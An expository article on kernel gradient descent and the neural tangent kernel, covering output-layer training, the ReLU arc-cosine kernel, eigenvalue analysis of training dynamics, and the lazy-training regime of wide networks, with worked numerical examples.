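# Kernel gradient descent and the linear regime of neural-network training

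## What do kernel, gradient descent and risk mean here?

Kernel gradient descent describes neural-network training in terms of the network's predictions rather than its weights. Ordinary gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, which also changes the predictions. For some networks, the prediction at any input changes by a weighted sum of the current errors on the training data, and the weighting depends only on how similar that input is to each training input. The function that measures this similarity is the kernel. If the kernel stays fixed during training, a problem that looks intractable in terms of the weights, which may number in the millions, becomes linear algebra on a matrix with one row per training example.

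The rule holds exactly, with a fixed kernel, when gradient descent trains only the last layer of a network. It holds approximately when gradient descent trains all the layers, if the network is very wide or suitably scaled. This is called the linear regime, or lazy training, because the network stays close to its first-order expansion around the starting weights. Outside the linear regime, the hidden layers change substantially, which is called feature learning, and no fixed kernel describes the result. For that reason, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) calls the fixed-kernel picture "analytically elegant but conceptually limited".

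### The network and its training

The training data are n pairs (x_i, y_i). Each input x_i is a list of d numbers, such as the grey levels of an image, and each label y_i is a single number. The simplest network for which all the questions arise has two layers:

f(x) = m^(-1/2) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with r running from 1 to m.

Hidden unit r takes the inner product of the input with its hidden weights w_r, then applies the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The network multiplies each activation by its output weight a_r and adds up the products over all m hidden units, where m is the width.

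Before training, each w_r is drawn at random from N(0, I), so its d entries are independent standard normal numbers. The output weights usually start at random too. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) sets each a_r to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The factor m^(-1/2) then ensures that the typical size of the output doesn't grow or shrink with m. For an input of length 1, the average of σ(w_r·x)² is one half, so the variance of f(x) at the start is also one half for every m. When m is large, each unit contributes very little to the output, and much of the theory of wide networks relies on this.

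Gradient descent can train only some of these weights. If it trains only the a_r, the hidden activations are random features, because their weights are drawn at random and never change. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats this as the simplest model behind the theory of wide networks. Arora and colleagues instead fix the a_r and train the w_r, while practical training updates both.

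Write f for the vector of the n predictions on the training inputs and y for the vector of labels. The residual is r = f − y, with one entry per training point, positive where the prediction is too high and negative where it is too low. (The letter does double duty in this literature: as a subscript on a or w it numbers a hidden unit.) The loss is the total squared loss

L = ½‖f − y‖² = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)².

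The factor ½ is there for convenience. It cancels on differentiation, so the gradient of L with respect to the predictions is simply r.

One step of gradient descent replaces the trained weights θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size, or learning rate. By the chain rule, ∇L(θ) is a sum over training points of the residual at that point times the gradient of the prediction there. For an output weight this gives

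a_r ← a_r − η m^(-1/2) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) σ(w_r·x_i).

If the predictions are mostly too high on the inputs that activate unit r, the unit's output weight goes down. Each step uses all n training points, whereas most practical training uses a small random batch per step. Many theorems let η shrink towards zero, so the steps become a continuous motion called gradient flow. This shortens the proofs, but they then don't address how large a step can be.

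### Two kinds of risk

The training risk is the loss L on the training points, which gradient descent lowers directly. The population risk is the expected squared error on a new pair (x, y) from the same distribution, E[(f(x) − y)²]. Because the distribution is unknown, the population risk can only be estimated, using data held out from training. On the same scale, the training risk is 2L/n, the mean squared error on the training points.

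Training risk and population risk can differ. Suppose that each label is y = g(x) + ξ, where g is a fixed function and ξ is random noise with mean zero and variance 0.04. The best possible predictor is g, which has a population risk of 0.04. A network with more weights than training points can often fit every label exactly, including the noise. Its training risk is then zero, while its population risk is at least 0.04 and may be far higher. Results about how fast the training risk L falls are therefore about optimisation, and showing that the error on new data is small requires a separate argument.

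### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x') of two inputs that is positive semidefinite, meaning that for any inputs x_1, …, x_n and any numbers c_1, …, c_n, the sum Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) is never negative. Kernels usually come from choosing a list of features φ(x) for each input and taking inner products, k(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x'). The double sum is then the squared length of the vector Σ_i c_i φ(x_i), so it cannot be negative.

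For a network, one choice of features comes from training itself. Take as the features of x the derivatives of the output f(x) with respect to every trained weight. Their inner product,

Θ(x, x') = ∇_θ f(x)·∇_θ f(x'),

is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, a name that comes from Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It is large when a small change of weights that raises the prediction at x also raises the prediction at x'. This is a notion of similarity that belongs to the network, and two images that look alike to a person need not be close under it.

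In the two-layer network, the NTK depends on which weights gradient descent trains. If it trains only the output weights, the derivative with respect to a_r is m^(-1/2) σ(w_r·x), and the NTK is (1/m) Σ_r σ(w_r·x) σ(w_r·x'). This output-layer kernel is an inner product of hidden activations. If gradient descent trains only the hidden weights, the gradient with respect to w_r is m^(-1/2) a_r x when w_r·x is positive and zero otherwise. With every a_r equal to +1 or −1, the NTK is then x·x' times the fraction of hidden units that are active on both inputs. Training both layers gives the sum of the two kernels.

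When the hidden weights are Gaussian and m is large, the fraction of units active on both inputs approaches (π − α)/(2π), where α is the angle between the inputs in radians. This gives the closed formula that Arora and colleagues use. For inputs of length 1, the hidden-layer kernel is 0.5 between an input and itself, about 0.36 between inputs 30 degrees apart, and 0 between inputs at right angles.

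The NTK in this example can change during training because it depends on which units are active, and that depends on the trained weights w_r. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the term "empirical kernel" for the kernel computed from an actual finite network with its particular random draw of weights. The output-layer kernel stays fixed during training because its formula contains no trained weight.

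### Eigenvectors as patterns of error

The kernel matrix K is the n × n table with entries K_ij = k(x_i, x_j). For example, if three training inputs have length 1, with the first two 30 degrees apart and the third at right angles to both, then the rows of K under the hidden-layer kernel are (0.50, 0.36, 0), (0.36, 0.50, 0) and (0, 0, 0.50).

A vector with n entries puts one number on each training point, so one can read it as a set of errors: this much too high here, that much too low there. Multiplying such a vector by K generally changes its shape, as errors on one point spill over to similar points. An eigenvector is a vector v whose shape survives. It satisfies Kv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue, so multiplication by K only rescales it. The three-point matrix has these:

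| Eigenvector | Pattern of error | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | Equal errors on the two neighbouring inputs | 0.86 |
| (0, 0, 1) | An error on the isolated input alone | 0.50 |
| (1, −1, 0) | Opposite errors on the two neighbours | 0.14 |

Because K is symmetric, it has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and every residual is a sum of multiples of them. For example, the residual (0.5, 0.3, −0.2) is 0.4 times (1, 1, 0), plus 0.1 times (1, −1, 0), minus 0.2 times (0, 0, 1). One step of kernel gradient descent changes the training predictions by −ηKr, so each pattern in the residual shrinks or grows at a rate set by its own eigenvalue, independently of the others. With small steps, the error that the two neighbours share disappears about six times as fast as the difference between them, because the network responds to the two inputs in much the same way, which makes it easier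 to move both predictions together than to separate them.

The eigenvalues are ordered from the largest, λ_1 (also written λ_max), to the smallest, λ_n (λ_min). None is negative, because the kernel is positive semidefinite. If an eigenvalue is zero, the model cannot correct the corresponding pattern of error, as Zhao points out for the linear case. This happens, for example, when two identical inputs have different labels.

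### Total loss and average loss

The eigenvalues of K add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. In the example every diagonal entry is 0.5, so with n training points the eigenvalues total n/2 and average 0.5. The largest one usually grows with n, because many inputs resemble one another. Some authors divide the loss by n to avoid this growth. Arora and colleagues use the total loss, and so does Zhao in deriving the NTK. Jacot and colleagues average over the data set. Lee and colleagues write their equations for the total loss but plot the average.

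From here on, we use the total loss, with no factor of 1/n in K. Dividing the loss by n divides its gradient by n, so the same update needs a step size n times as large. Some papers also drop the ½, which doubles the gradient. The last row of the conversion table below uses n = 1,000, λ = 50 and η = 0.01.

| | ½‖f − y‖² | ‖f − y‖²/(2n) | ‖f − y‖²/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | λ | λ/n | 2λ/n |
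| Step size for the same update | η | nη | nη/2 |
| Example | 50 and 0.01 | 0.05 and 10 | 0.1 and 5 |

The product of eigenvalue and step size determines how training behaves, and it is 0.5 in every column. A learning rate is hard to interpret without its loss convention. Its effect also depends on how the network is scaled. Jacot and colleagues use a learning rate of 1.0, which they compare to a rate of 0.01 in a conventionally scaled network of width 100.

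### Origins

Most of these ideas are older than the name. Landweber (1951), in *An iteration formula for Fredholm integral equations of the first kind*, introduced an iteration equivalent to gradient descent on a squared loss for a linear model. Neal (1994) showed that a random network with Gaussian output weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht built random features whose inner products approximate a chosen kernel and trained a linear model on them, which takes much less computation than handling the full kernel matrix of a large data set. Jacot and colleagues then applied the kernel approach to networks in which every layer is trained, and proved that in the limit of infinite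 width the NTK no longer depends on the random initialization and stays constant during training.

Real networks have finite width and are trained with finite step sizes, which leaves three questions. What is the reduction from weights to a kernel, and which networks does it cover? What does a fixed kernel predict about the largest usable step size, the speed of training and the error on new data? Where do those predictions fail, either because the steps are too large or because the network learns features that its initial kernel lacks?

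## Why is training only the output layer the same as kernel gradient descent?

With the hidden weights frozen, gradient descent changes only the output weights a_r. The network is then a linear model because its output depends linearly on these weights, although it is still a nonlinear function of the input x because each hidden unit applies a ReLU. The equivalence with kernel gradient descent follows from the linearity in a_r in a few lines of algebra.

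### From a weight update to a prediction update

The feature matrix Ψ contains the hidden activations on the training inputs, with one row per training point and one column per hidden unit. The entry for point i and unit r is m^(-1/2) σ(w_r·x_i). The vector of training predictions is f = Ψa. The output-layer kernel matrix is K = ΨΨᵀ, because K_ij is the inner product of rows i and j of Ψ.

The gradient of the loss ½‖Ψa − y‖² with respect to a is Ψᵀr, where r = f − y is the residual. One step of gradient descent is therefore

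a ← a − ηΨᵀr.

Multiplying both sides by Ψ turns weights into predictions:

f ← f − ηΨΨᵀr = f − ηKr.

The labels stay the same, so subtracting y from both sides gives

r ← (I − ηK)r.

After t steps the residual is (I − ηK)^t r_0, where r_0 is the initial residual. Zhao derives the same recursion for least squares in general and calls it the algebraic skeleton of NTK proofs.

The same calculation works at an input x outside the training set. Let ψ(x) be the list of its m scaled activations, so that f(x) = ψ(x)·a. The step changes this prediction by −η ψ(x)·Ψᵀr, which is

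−η Σ_i k(x, x_i) r_i.

A training point whose prediction is too low therefore raises the prediction at x.

A network with two hidden units is enough to check this by hand. The inputs x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.5, 0.866) have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, and the hidden weights are w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1). The first unit has activations 1 and 0.5 on the two inputs, and the second has 0 and 0.866. With the factor 2^(-1/2), the rows of Ψ are (0.707, 0) and (0.354, 0.612), so K has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it.

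Let the labels be 1 and 0, start the output weights at zero and set η = 1. The residual is (−1, 0), the weight update gives a = (0.707, 0), and the new predictions are 0.5 and 0.25. The kernel update gives the same predictions, since −Kr is the first column of K. The step raises the prediction at x_2 from the correct value of 0 to 0.25 because the first hidden unit is active on both inputs.

### Exact at every width

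The derivation does not require a large m or a small η. The linear regime approximates the network by its first-order expansion around the starting weights, and this expansion is exact everywhere for a function that is linear in its weights. Lee and colleagues note that a network of any depth is identical to its linearisation if gradient descent trains only the last layer. For a deep network, Ψ then holds the activations of the last hidden layer. Lee and colleagues also train a bias in the output layer, which acts as an extra feature with the same value on every input and adds a constant to the kernel.

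The equivalence is no longer exact when gradient descent also changes the hidden weights. The output contains the products a_r σ(w_r·x), and a step that changes both factors produces a term of order η² that a first-order expansion omits.

Jacot and colleagues put the argument in a more general form before they turn to fully trained networks. They start from a kernel k and draw P random functions g_1, …, g_P independently, from any distribution for which the average of g_p(x) g_p(x') is k(x, x'). The model is the linear combination P^(-1/2) Σ_p θ_p g_p(x), and gradient descent trains the coefficients θ_p. By the algebra above, this is kernel gradient descent with the kernel

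(1/P) Σ_p g_p(x) g_p(x').

Training only the output layer is the same as kernel gradient descent for any finite number P of random features g_p. The law of large numbers is needed only to show that the random kernel approaches k as P grows. Choosing g_p(x) = σ(w_p·x) gives the two-layer network, but random cosines also work. Jacot and colleagues write the argument for gradient flow, but it holds for steps of any size because the model is linear in the trained weights.

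When only the output layer is trained, a network of any width follows kernel gradient descent exactly, but the kernel varies less with the random hidden weights as the width grows. Two networks of width 20 with different random hidden weights can have quite different kernels, while at width one million the two kernels are nearly the same.

Theories of trained networks also often start from a network with frozen hidden weights. In *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, Karchmer and Malach (2025) summarise convergence proofs based on the observation that gradient descent moves the hidden weights of a very wide network so little that they could have stayed at their random starting values. They add that the NTK goes beyond these last-layer features.

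### The ReLU kernel

As m grows, the average over hidden units becomes an expectation over a single Gaussian weight vector w, and the kernel tends to k(x, x') = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x')]. For inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, this has a closed form:

k(x, x') = (1/2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

Only the part of w in the plane of the two inputs matters. This part has a uniformly random direction, and its squared length averages 2. Both inner products are positive when the direction is within 90 degrees of both inputs, which leaves a range of π − θ radians. Integrating the product of the two cosines over this range gives ½(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ). Multiplying by the average squared length and dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

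Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived a family of such kernels, called arc-cosine kernels, with one for each power of the ReLU. Their version of the kernel above is twice as large, so the kernel between an input and itself equals the input's squared length. For inputs of other lengths, the formula above is multiplied by ‖x‖‖x'‖.

| Angle between inputs | Output-layer kernel |
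|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 |
| 30° | 0.440 |
| 60° | 0.305 |
| 90° | 0.159 |
| 120° | 0.054 |
| 180° | 0 |

For two inputs at right angles, the output-layer kernel is 0.159, whereas the hidden-layer kernel is zero. The output-layer value is positive because a quarter of the hidden units are active on both inputs, and activations are never negative, so their products cannot cancel. As a result, for 1,000 training inputs all at right angles to one another, the pattern with equal errors on every point has an eigenvalue of about 159.5, and every other pattern has 0.34.

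For two unit inputs 60 degrees apart, the kernel matrix has rows (0.5, 0.3045) and (0.3045, 0.5). A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with equal diagonal entries always has the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the eigenvalues are the sum and the difference of its two distinct entries:

| Eigenvector | Pattern of error | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Both predictions wrong by the same amount | 0.8045 |
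| (1, −1) | Predictions wrong by opposite amounts | 0.1955 |

The kernel of the two-unit network above had eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 for the same inputs. Training the network was exactly equivalent to gradient descent with that kernel, but the kernel only roughly approximated the limiting kernel.

### How fast a finite layer approaches the limit

Each entry of K is an average of m independent products, so its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Cho and Saul's family also includes a kernel for the squared ReLU, which gives the mean square of those products and lets us calculate the size of the error. For unit inputs, the standard deviation is 1.12/√m for a diagonal entry and 0.78/√m for the entry at 60 degrees. At width 100 these are 0.11 and 0.08, which are large compared with the entries' values of 0.5 and 0.3045. At width 10,000 they are 0.011 and 0.008.

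Accurate entries don't guarantee accurate eigenvalues, because many small errors can add up across a large matrix. Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices*, measure the error matrix by the greatest length it can give a vector of length 1, which bounds the error in every eigenvalue. For n nearly orthogonal inputs of length about 1 and a network of width m, this error is of order √(n/m), so the width has to be large compared with the number of training points. With n = 1,000, √(n/m) equals 0.1 when there are 100,000 hidden units. If the width grows only in proportion to n, this error does not shrink to zero, even though each entry converges to its limit.

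The bound assumes an activation that averages zero on a standard normal input. The ReLU averages 0.40, so the bound applies to it only after subtracting that constant. Without the subtraction, K has an eigenvalue that grows in proportion to n, as in the example with 1,000 inputs. The absolute error grows too, so a relative error is more informative. *Overparameterized random feature regression with nearly orthogonal data* (2022) bounds the error relative to K by √(n/m) times a power of log m, without assuming any distribution for the inputs. Each eigenvalue of the finite-width kernel, including the small ones, is then correct to within that fraction. Both results concern nearly orthogonal inputs, but photographs or sentences are usually much more similar to one another.

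### Where training ends

Every step adds a combination of the rows of Ψ to the output weights. After any number of steps, the weights are a_0 + Ψᵀc, where a_0 is the starting vector and c_i is −η times the sum of all past residuals at training point i. The network's function is therefore

f(x) = f_0(x) + Σ_i c_i k(x, x_i),

with f_0 the function before training. The trained network is its starting function plus one multiple of the kernel for each training point, however many hidden units it has.

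Suppose that K is invertible and that the step size is small enough for the iteration to converge. The residual then tends to zero, which fixes c. If the output weights start at zero, c = K⁻¹y and the limit is

f(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ y,

where K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the n training inputs. This function passes through every label.

When m is larger than n, infinitely many choices of output weights fit the labels, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest one, a = ΨᵀK⁻¹y. Any other vector that fits the labels has the form a + b, where b is nonzero and Ψb = 0. Since a is a combination of the rows of Ψ and b is perpendicular to all of them, ‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², which is larger than ‖a‖². Gradient descent finds the shortest solution without a penalty on large weights in the loss, because it starts at zero and its updates stay in the span of the rows of Ψ. Zhao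 states the same result for functions: among all functions that fit the data, training selects the one with the smallest norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that can be built from the kernel.

The squared length of the final weights is yᵀK⁻¹y, which measures how hard the labels are to fit with this kernel. In the two-point example it is 2.5 for the labels (1, 1) and 10.2 for the labels (1, −1), because the network needs larger weights to separate similar inputs than to give them the same value. The interpolant also determines the prediction at every other input. At the unit vector halfway between the two training inputs, the prediction is 1.09 for the labels (1, 1) and 0 for the labels (1, −1).

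With an explicit penalty on the weights, the objective becomes ‖f − y‖² + ρ‖a‖² with ρ > 0, and the best predictor is K(x, X)(K + ρI)⁻¹y. Wang and Zhu use this predictor to compare finite networks with their limit. Setting ρ = 0 gives the predictor that gradient descent converges to when started from zero.

#### A nonzero start

Output weights usually start at random, and this leaves a trace. By the closed-form solution that Lee and colleagues give, the limit of training gains the extra term

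f_0(x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ f_0(X),

where f_0(X) is the vector of starting predictions on the training inputs. This is the starting function minus its own kernel interpolation. It is zero at every training input, so the training loss gives no sign of it, but elsewhere it adds noise to the predictions.

If the output weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the extra term has mean 0 and variance k(x, x) − K(x, X)K⁻¹K(X, x). In the two-point example with the limiting kernel, the output at any unit input has a standard deviation of 0.71 before training. After training, the standard deviation is 0.13 at the input halfway between the two training inputs. It is still 0.71 at the input in the opposite direction, because the data carry almost no information about the output there.

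In the infinite-width limit, Bayesian inference gives this same uncertainty. The random starting network is a Gaussian process, and Lee and colleagues show that training only its output layer to convergence produces a draw from that process conditioned on the labels. When gradient descent trains all the layers, the result generally doesn't match Bayesian inference.

The extra term is undesirable when the goal is a single prediction. Averaging many networks with different starting output weights shrinks it, and starting the output weights at zero removes it. This model can still train from zero because the first update, −ηΨᵀr, doesn't require nonzero output weights.

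#### Fewer hidden units than training points

The rank of K is at most m, so if there are fewer hidden units than training points, at least n − m of its eigenvalues are zero. Gradient descent does not change the components of the residual along the corresponding eigenvectors. Training then converges to the least-squares fit, which is the closest the m features can come to the labels. The formula for the limit from a zero start still holds with K⁻¹ replaced by the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero.

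For example, if we remove the second hidden unit from the hand-worked network, so that m = 1, the activations are 1 and 0.5, and K has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25). Its eigenvalues are 1.25 and 0, and the pattern (1, −2) has eigenvalue 0. With labels 1 and 0, training ends at predictions of 0.8 and 0.4. The remaining residual, (−0.2, 0.4), is a multiple of (1, −2), so further training doesn't change it.

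K can be invertible only if there are at least as many hidden units as training points, but having that many doesn't guarantee it. Each input has probability 2^(-m) of activating none of the hidden units, which gives a row of zeros in Ψ and makes K singular. If the hidden units have no biases, two training inputs that point in the same direction also make K singular, because their rows in Ψ are proportional. For nearly orthogonal inputs and a centred nonlinear activation, Wang and Zhu prove that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above a positive constant once m is much larger than n.

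### Other losses

The squared loss entered the derivation at only one point, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions was r. For any differentiable loss, let g be that gradient, with one entry per training point. The weight update is a ← a − ηΨᵀg, and multiplying by Ψ gives

f ← f − ηKg.

This equivalence is again exact at every width. Jacot and colleagues define kernel gradient descent at this level of generality. In their account, the loss gradient is defined only at the training points, and the kernel extends it to all other inputs. With infinitesimal steps, the loss falls at a rate proportional to gᵀKg, which is positive when K is positive definite and g is not zero.

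Squared loss allows a closed-form solution because g is a linear function of f, so each step multiplies the residual by the same matrix. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, g is the predicted probability minus the label, and the probability is a nonlinear function of f. The patterns of error then no longer evolve independently, and Lee and colleagues solve the equation numerically.

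The end point also differs, because cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights on data that the model can classify perfectly. Larger outputs with the correct signs always lower the loss further, so the output weights grow without bound and only their direction can converge. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, analyse training of the output layer alone with the exponential loss, which decays in the same way for large correct outputs. They prove that gradient descent starting from zero output weights approaches the max-margin classifier for the random features, which is a kernel support vector machine.

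With labels of +1 and −1, the max-margin classifier is, up to scale, the function of smallest norm with y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 at every training point. Training with squared loss leads to the function of smallest norm with y_i f(x_i) = 1 at every training point. The two functions coincide in the two-point example. They usually differ in a larger data set, because the max-margin classifier allows y_i f(x_i) to be well above 1 at easy points, while squared loss penalizes any excess over 1, so training removes it.

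## When does a network with all layers trained follow the same equation?

When gradient descent trains every layer, the residual still follows a kernel equation, but the kernel changes during training. The derivation is the same as for the output layer, with the feature matrix Ψ replaced by the Jacobian J. This matrix holds the gradients of the training predictions, with one row per training point and one column per trained weight. Under gradient flow, the residual satisfies

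dr/dt = −JJᵀr = −K_t r,

where K_t is the matrix of the empirical NTK at time t. This equation is exact at every width and depth. A similar exact formula holds for a finite step, r ← (I − ηJ̄Jᵀ)r, where J̄ is the average of the Jacobian along the line from the old weights to the new ones.

Unlike Ψ, J changes with the hidden weights, so the equation generally has no closed-form solution. The fixed-kernel equation is a good approximation only if K_t stays close to K_0 until the residual is nearly zero.

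One small model is simple enough to solve exactly. It has a single training input, x = 1, with label y, and m hidden units without a ReLU, so f = m^(-1/2) Σ_r a_r w_r. Its kernel is a single number, K = (1/m) Σ_r (a_r² + w_r²), which is about 2 for a large m and standard normal starting weights. Gradient flow gives df/dt = −Kr and dK/dt = −(4/m) f r. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives

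K_t² = K_0² + (4/m)(f_t² − f_0²).

Suppose the output starts at 0, the kernel starts at 2 and the label is 1. By the end of training, the kernel has grown to 2.83 with one hidden unit, to 2.01 with 100 units and to 2.0001 with 10,000. With 100 units and a label of 10, it grows to 2.83 because the prediction has to change ten times as much.

### The first-order expansion

The linearised network replaces f by its first-order expansion around the starting weights θ_0:

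f_lin(x) = f_0(x) + ∇_θ f_0(x)·(θ − θ_0).

The linearized model's features are the gradients ∇_θ f_0(x), which don't change during training, so everything derived for the output layer also holds here, with J_0 replacing Ψ and K_0 as the fixed kernel. If K_0 is invertible and training converges, the weights end at the point closest to θ_0 that fits all the labels. The squared distance from θ_0 to that point is r_0ᵀK_0⁻¹r_0.

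Any smooth network stays close to its linearisation at the very beginning of training. In lazy training, the two stay close until the end.

### The kernel of an infinitely wide network

In a very wide network, K_0 hardly depends on the random draw of the weights, and Jacot and colleagues give a recursion for its limit. The recursion goes through the network one layer at a time and keeps track of two functions of a pair of inputs. S_ℓ(x, x') is the covariance of the values that a unit in layer ℓ receives on the two inputs, before the activation function. Θ_ℓ(x, x') is the NTK of the network cut off at that layer. Both start as the inner product x·x'. Each further layer gives

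S_{ℓ+1} = E[σ(u) σ(v)],

D_{ℓ+1} = E[σ'(u) σ'(v)],

Θ_{ℓ+1} = S_{ℓ+1} + Θ_ℓ D_{ℓ+1}.

Here u and v are jointly normal with mean zero, variances S_ℓ(x, x) and S_ℓ(x', x'), and covariance S_ℓ(x, x'). (Jacot and colleagues also divide the first inner product by the input dimension and include biases.)

The term S_{ℓ+1} is the output-layer kernel, which comes from training the output layer, and the term Θ_ℓ D_{ℓ+1} comes from training the layers below. A change in a lower weight reaches the output through the units above it, and a ReLU unit passes the change on only when it is active. D_{ℓ+1} is the probability that a unit is active on both inputs. As the width grows, the change in each hidden activation shrinks to zero, but Jacot and colleagues point out that the combined effect remains significant. The lower layers therefore contribute to the fit even in the infinite-width limit.

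In the earlier example of two unit inputs 60 degrees apart, the output layer contributes 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.3045 off it. A unit is active on any one input with probability 1/2 and on both with probability 1/3. The hidden layer therefore adds 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.1667 off it. Training both layers gives 1.0 and 0.4712. The eigenvectors are the same for all three matrices, so the eigenvalues add up too:

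| Pattern of error | Output layer only | Hidden layer only | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.8045 | 0.6667 | 1.4712 |
| (1, −1) | 0.1955 | 0.3333 | 0.5288 |

At the same small step size, training the hidden layer as well makes the shared error shrink 1.8 times as fast and the opposite errors 2.7 times as fast. The hidden layer helps more with the opposite errors because its kernel distinguishes the two inputs better.

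A second hidden layer requires one more round of the recursion, which gives a kernel with 0.75 on the diagonal and 0.338 off it. Each of the three layers of weights contributes 0.25 to the diagonal, so the output layer's share falls from a half to a third.

### Why the kernel barely moves

The standard proof that wide networks reach zero training loss rests on three facts. A well-conditioned kernel makes the loss fall, a falling loss keeps the weights near their initial values, and weights near their initial values keep the kernel well conditioned. As Zhao notes, this argument is circular unless handled carefully. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) give it for a simple case, a two-layer ReLU network with output weights fixed at +1 or −1, inputs of length 1 and bounded labels. Let λ_0 be the smallest eigenvalue of the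 infinite-width hidden-layer kernel matrix. It is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel. If the network is wide enough, the smallest eigenvalue of K_0 is at least ¾λ_0 with high probability.

Suppose first that the smallest eigenvalue of K_t stays above λ_0/2. Then

d‖r‖²/dt = −2rᵀK_t r ≤ −λ_0‖r‖²,

so ‖r‖² falls at least as fast as e^(−λ_0 t). The kernel doesn't have to stay constant for this, as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays above the bound.

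The weights then move only a limited distance. Each hidden weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m)‖r‖, because the network multiplies every unit's activation by m^(-1/2). Since ‖r‖ decays exponentially, the total distance is at most a constant times √(n/m)‖r_0‖/λ_0, however long training lasts.

The last step works because this kernel depends on the weights only through which units are active on which inputs. A unit can switch on or off for input x_i only if its weight vector moves at least |w_r(0)·x_i|. Because w_r(0)·x_i follows a standard normal distribution, it lies within R of zero with probability at most about 0.8R. If no weight vector moves farther than some R of order λ_0/n², so few units switch that the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ_0/2.

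The permitted distance R doesn't depend on the width m, while the distance the weights travel shrinks as 1/√m. When m is large enough, the weights therefore travel less than R. If some weight vector did reach distance R, there would be a first moment when it did. The kernel would have been well conditioned until then, so the weight vector would have moved less than R, which is a contradiction. The three facts therefore hold throughout training. Du and colleagues extend the argument to finite steps, and also to gradient flow on both layers, which requires a width larger by a logarithmic factor.

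They also trained on 1,000 random points from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with random normal labels. In wider networks, the loss fell faster, fewer units switched between active and inactive, and the largest distance any weight vector moved was smaller.

Widening the network doesn't reduce the total distance its weights move. In the two-point example with labels (1, −1), training both layers of the linearised network from zero output moves the weights by a squared distance of 2/0.5288 = 3.78, or a distance of 1.94, at any large width. With 10,000 hidden units, the starting weight vector has 30,000 entries and a length of about 173. The movement is spread across all these entries, so the weights of a typical unit move about 0.02.

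### From convergence to linear training

Convergence only requires a lower bound on the eigenvalues of K_t. For the network to follow its linearisation, K_t must also stay close to K_0. Lee and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks of any depth whose hidden layers all have width m. Let λ_min and λ_max be the extreme eigenvalues of the infinite-width NTK matrix. If λ_min is positive and the step size satisfies

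η < 2/(λ_min + λ_max),

which prevents the steps from overshooting, then with probability arbitrarily close to 1 these three quantities are of order m^(-1/2) at all times during training:

- the gap |f_t(x) − f_lin,t(x)| at any given input of length at most 1
- the scaled weight movement ‖θ_t − θ_0‖/√m
- the change in the kernel matrix, ‖K_t − K_0‖.

The training set stays fixed as m grows, and the constants implied by "of order" depend on the size of the training set and the depth of the network.

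The proof first uses the argument above to show that the kernel is stable, then compares the exact equation with the linearised one. The two differ by a forcing term, (K_t − K_0)r, which is of order m^(-1/2) and decays exponentially along with the residual. Its accumulated effect on the predictions therefore stays of order m^(-1/2), however long training lasts.

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit, but only for gradient flow over a fixed time and with the layer widths going to infinity one after another. The theorem of Lee and colleagues covers finite steps, all times and layers that widen together. It also holds for the conventional parameterisation, which puts the factor m^(-1/2) into the size of the starting weights instead of the network's formula, provided the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The theorem assumes that the activation function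 has a Lipschitz derivative, so its slope cannot jump. This excludes the ReLU, although most of the paper's experiments use it.

The bound on the kernel's change is probably larger than necessary. In the exactly solvable model above, the kernel grows from 2 to about 2 + 1/m, a change of order 1/m rather than m^(-1/2). Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, derive the same order for the average change of the NTK in deep networks, including those trained on small random batches. Their derivation relies on a conjecture about how certain averages over the random weights scale with width. They prove the conjecture for linear networks, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, and for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal. For other networks, they support it with numerical evidence at widths from 128 to 8,192.

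### Scaling the output

A network can also train lazily without being wide. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, ask whether a gradient step can reduce the loss substantially before it changes the Jacobian noticeably. For squared loss, this is the case when

κ = ‖f_0 − y‖ · ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1, where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the predictions with respect to the weights, at the start of training. A large residual makes training less lazy because the weights have farther to go. So does a large second derivative, because the Jacobian then changes more along the way. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

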